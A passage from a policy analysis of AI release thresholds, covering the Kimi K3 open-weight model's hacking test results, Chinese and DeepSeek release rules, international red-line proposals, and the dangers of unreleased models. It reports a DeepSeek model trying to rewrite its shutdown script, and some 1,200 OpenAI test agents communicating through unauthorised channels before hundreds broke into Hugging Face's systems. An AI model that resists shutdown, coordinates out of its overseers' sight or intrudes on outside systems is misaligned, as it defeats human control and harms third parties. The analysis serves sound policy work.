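| Reasons | Lutnick's first letter gave none. | Written findings for the developer and a public summary |
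| A chance to fix the problem | The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had one. | Several days' notice, except in an emergency |
| Deadlines | The June letter applied "until further notice". | An emergency order that ends after 14 days unless a court extends it |
| Appeal | A separate company sued, and Anthropic negotiated. | A hearing within days before judges who can see classified evidence |
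| Independent decisions | The Commerce Secretary and the NSA director both work for the president. | An agency whose leaders serve fixed terms |

Published criteria would have to cover a model's safeguards as well as its skills, since the dispute over Fable was about its filters. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first of these, though that rating has the same weakness as other measures of marginal risk. The scale would be useful to a regulator, who should not leave the scoring to the companies.

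Under the 14-day limit in the table, Anthropic could have restored Fable on 26 June unless Commerce had persuaded a court that the danger remained. That default is sensible for a model that runs on a company's own computers, but not for open weights. The government should have to decide on open weights by a deadline, but the developer should still need permission if the government misses it.

A quick appeal is probably the most valuable protection against a decision motivated by a grudge, because it forces officials to defend their evidence to someone who doesn't work for the president. It suits Mowshowitz's proposal, in which the government acts first, better than Anthropic's draft bill. A judge would still have to decide how much uncertainty in the tests justified keeping a model off the market.

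An independent agency would be less protected from political pressure than its name suggests. In 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission even though the law allowed removal only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. Fixed terms can discourage political pressure but may not stop a determined president. Even if the agency's leaders lost their independence, published reasons and access to a court would still be useful, because a company could show that officials had treated its model differently from a competitor's.

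## Whether a national threshold works across borders and inside companies

Even an American threshold with published criteria and a quick appeal would apply only to companies under American law, and only to models they tried to release. It would not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot AI from launching Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, or from letting anyone download its weights by the end of the month. Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 on general tests. The threshold also would not have prevented a break-in reported in July, in which a model OpenAI had not released got into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

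### What Kimi K3 could do

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the model scored 57 on an index of nine tests of economically useful work, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The gap in hacking was much wider. For UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked the model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview first beat in April, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of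 its ten attempts.

How far behind the model was therefore depends on the threshold. If a law had covered any model that could complete The Last Ones even once, an open-weight model would have crossed the threshold less than four months after the first closed one. Kimi K3 would have stayed below a threshold that covered only models able to produce a working attack on V8.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone with the weights can try to remove those safeguards. A criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and the public version of Fable 5 might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3, even though it was the weaker model.

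### How long the gap is

Most recent estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October, when the Chinese model GLM-5.3 led the open-weight group. Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January.

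Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and probably six. He also thought each month now brought more progress than before, so a shorter lag can still mean a large difference in ability.

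If the October estimate for hacking still holds, an open-weight model as skilled at hacking as GPT-6 Astra will appear in March or April 2027. AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight developers would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### How American officials and companies responded

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had violated export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). US officials also alleged that Moonshot had trained the model on the answers of American models, but researchers interviewed for Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to a lack of evidence. Both allegations concern how Moonshot built the model, and even if they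 are true, acting on them would not remove any existing copies.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should have to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models yet. The framework the White House finished in August did not fill this gap, because it reportedly does not cover open models, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also noted. The Commerce Department had used export law against Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the department treated giving someone access to a model as an export. That law did not help with Kimi K3, which was coming into the country.

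OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by them could become "a dystopian hellscape" (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the problem more usefully. He wrote that most AI policy assumes a few companies control the strongest models and can filter requests or check who their customers are (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Once the weights are public, no company can do either for everyone who uses the model. Clark's argument is sound even though his employer, like Ball's, sells closed models.

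American companies have begun building on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, released a legal model based on it in August, according to *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. A US ban on Chinese models would hurt companies like Harvey, while criminals and developers abroad could keep using the models.

### What a ban achieves if it only delays access

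A release ban applies to the company that publishes a model, but downloaded weights work the same in every country. If one country lets a developer publish the weights, people elsewhere can copy them, even if their own governments ban such releases.

Suppose a government holds a model back for D months, and an equally dangerous open-weight model appears abroad after L months. Attackers wait for whichever comes first, so the ban delays them by

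min(D, L).

If L is six months, a four-month ban delays attackers by four months. A twelve-month ban delays them by only six, although ordinary users lose the model for the full twelve. The government should therefore review a restriction when a rival open-weight model appears, and test whether the rival has the same dangerous skill. Although Kimi K3 was nearly as good as Fable on general tests, it was far worse at writing exploits, so it would not have justified lifting the limits on Mythos 5 in July.

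A six-month delay is long enough for some useful work. For example, browser makers could use it to shorten the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were published but not yet delivered into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

A national government also keeps some control after publication. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. Most people therefore need a hosting company, which a government can require to filter requests and check customers. Moonshot already makes some large hosting businesses sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. However, this control is temporary. Epoch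 AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer catch up with the frontier within a year.

A ban may even lengthen the lag if foreign developers learn from the answers of American models, because it would deny them the withheld model's answers. Nobody has measured this effect.

### What China requires before release

China has required a form of approval for public AI services since 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must usually complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets numerical requirements for these services, such as refusing at least 95% of a set of test questions that a model should not answer. It mainly covers prohibited content, including political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. It has no threshold for how much a model may help someone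 build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly cover a company that only publishes model weights for people abroad.

The Chinese government could stop such a publication, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open models bring Chinese developers attention, investment and talent, and they undercut expensive American products. Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will change the policy, because the state already watches its internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might.

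On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. One stated aim was to prevent misuse of AI systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. The draft would also bar the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

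The ban on malicious-code technology is the closest the draft comes to a capability threshold, but the published accounts include no test or score for it. Almost any good coding model can write some malware, so officials would have to decide which models the ban covers. The draft also leaves large gaps, because it exempts foreign use through apps and paid interfaces, offers simpler licensing for open-source technology, and excludes anything already public.

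Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So far, registration appears to have recorded open releases without preventing them.

DeepSeek's own policy, published on 3 December, comes much closer to a release threshold. The company must approve open weights separately from hosted access, and before publishing any model, it tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes one reason for testing without filters. In tests by the research group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without the company's filters and in 12% of runs with them.

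Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how DeepSeek rates each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker in an area than the best open-weight model is rated L1, and DeepSeek may publish it after ordinary safety tests. A model that equals or beats the best open-weight model is rated L2, which requires stronger protections and approval from an ethics committee. A model that also equals the best closed models is rated L3. DeepSeek may publish it only if tests show that the remaining risk is far enough from the company's "red lines", the risks it will not accept.

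These levels shift whenever a competitor releases a model. A model that would have been in L2 before Kimi K3 was released could be in L1 afterwards without being any safer. The committee also consists mainly of DeepSeek staff, much like the groups that advise OpenAI's leaders. China's clearest release threshold for catastrophic risk therefore has the same weakness as the American ones, because the company that set it can change it.

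### Proposals for common international limits

An agreement between governments could close the gap if it covered every country with a capable developer. The table compares the three most prominent recent proposals.

| Proposal | What it would define | Who would verify it | Who has signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Dangerous uses and behaviours of AI to ban everywhere. Governments would choose them. | The organisers suggest an international technical body. | More than 200 public figures and 70 organisations at its launch, but no governments |
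| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Standard practices for containing AI models | A new international body that would collect incident reports | More than 400 scientists, but no governments |
| Manchester Compact, proposed by Britain in November 2026 | Shared principles on human control, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use | Independent checkers, whom Britain has not yet named | Nobody yet |

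The Global Call, which Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with strong enforcement. The organisers' examples included AI systems that control nuclear weapons, copy themselves without permission or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. But a ban on helping people build weapons would still have to specify an actor, a task and a test score before anyone could apply it to a model release.

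With less than a month left, governments had not reached such an agreement. The United States and China had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, which covers one of the organisers' examples. In September 2026 they also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne.

The scientists who wrote in October proposed a narrower system, in which companies would tell the international body about every security incident where a model escaped containment, and the reports would eventually become public, according to Alex Riehl of BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The letter would not set a release threshold, but the reports could help governments set one, because governments have few shared records of how often containment fails. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has gone further and suggested an international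 "technology stability board" that would also regulate the release of models.

The Manchester Compact is the only one of the three that began with a government. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek the agreement. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, both belong to the G20. However, the principles leave open how dangerous a model must be before a country stops its release. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds by early 2025, but governments still have none.

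Governments might find it easier to agree on a smaller rule that developers must keep every frontier model hosted for a month or two before publishing its weights. Foreign testers could check compliance by buying access, without inspecting anyone's offices. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for about eleven days before the planned release of its weights, and AISI and CAISI published their results in that time. To be useful as a threshold, the rule would also need a way to block publication, because AISI and CAISI had no power to stop the release if they had found something worse.

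### Models that companies never release

*When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, October 2025) argues that companies' private development of AI is a serious threat to society. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report led by Stix and published that April, describes how a company could use AI to speed up its own research until people could no longer oversee the systems it was building, or could gain enormous power before outsiders noticed. A release threshold does not cover either danger, because both can arise without a release.

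OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 showed that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and documents through unauthorised channels, according to Xinhua, citing an investigation by two American research organisations. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face was not taking part in the test and could not have protected itself by declining to buy the model. A rule against releasing the model would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing.

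A model barred from release could also get out through theft. A model as large as Kimi K3, stored at four bits per parameter, takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about three hours. If the company's systems allowed only 10 gigabytes a day to leave the computers that hold the weights, copying it would take 140 days, giving security staff far longer to notice. A release ban does not require such a limit, even though a model too dangerous to sell is more valuable to thieves.

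The danger that is hardest to observe from outside is a company's use of an unreleased model for research. Axios reported in July that an internal version of Astra had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, more than a month before OpenAI released the model. A model that can do this can also help to design its successor. Suppose a regulator blocks a release for six months, and the company uses the model internally to work 50% faster. By the end of the ban, the company would have made progress that would have taken nine months at its old pace. It would have a much stronger model that nobody outside the company had tested, before the public had access to the old one.

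A strict release threshold could therefore make the internal danger worse. If a company cannot sell a model, using it for research becomes the main way to recover its cost. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already fear that their strongest unreleased models are unsafe, and keeping those models internal was one option under discussion.

### Applying a threshold to training and internal use

A law could set requirements at several points before release. Bengio proposed this to the UN Security Council when he called for proof that a system is safe to train. For example, a developer planning a training run above a compute threshold might first have to show that its protections against theft work. It would then have to test the model for dangerous skills at intervals during training, such as each time the computation used doubled. If the model crossed a capability threshold, the developer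 could not connect it to the internet or let it work unsupervised until outside experts had tested its containment.

The law would also have to define internal use, which can range from an hour-long isolated test to thousands of copies writing the company's code. A practical rule might apply once a model first gets access to company systems or the internet. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it used Mythos Preview internally, so a review at that point need not take months. A stricter threshold could apply when AI does more than a set share of the company's research, though the company and the regulator would first have to agree on how to measure that share.

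Enforcing a threshold for internal use would cost much more than enforcing one for release, because outsiders can't see a model that runs only on a company's private servers. The regulator would need records of computing use, protection for employees who report violations, and probably inspectors on site. American nuclear regulators have stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Doing the same at half a dozen AI companies would be affordable, but the inspectors would need rare skills, and the companies could offer them far higher salaries than the regulator could.

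Inspectors would also see trade secrets and details of dangerous abilities that no outsider knows about. A leak could help competitors or attackers, and the regulator's files would become a target for spies. As with a release threshold, the regulator could keep the test tasks and technical details secret but disclose when a model crosses a threshold and what the company must do about it. It could publish incident reports once the company had repaired the fault.

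A rule that kept everyone at a company from using a strong model would also slow safety research, because researchers need access to the model to find its faults. The law could allow isolated safety tests from the start and restrict only wider use, but companies would then have a reason to call more of their research safety testing.

Internal limits are also harder to verify across borders than release limits. AISI and CAISI could test Kimi K3 because Moonshot was offering it to the public. They could not test a model that Moonshot kept for its own researchers, and Chinese testers have no way to examine what OpenAI runs privately. The two governments could exchange reports on such models through the channel they set up in September, but neither could check the other's reports for omissions unless the other allowed foreign inspectors into its companies' data centres.
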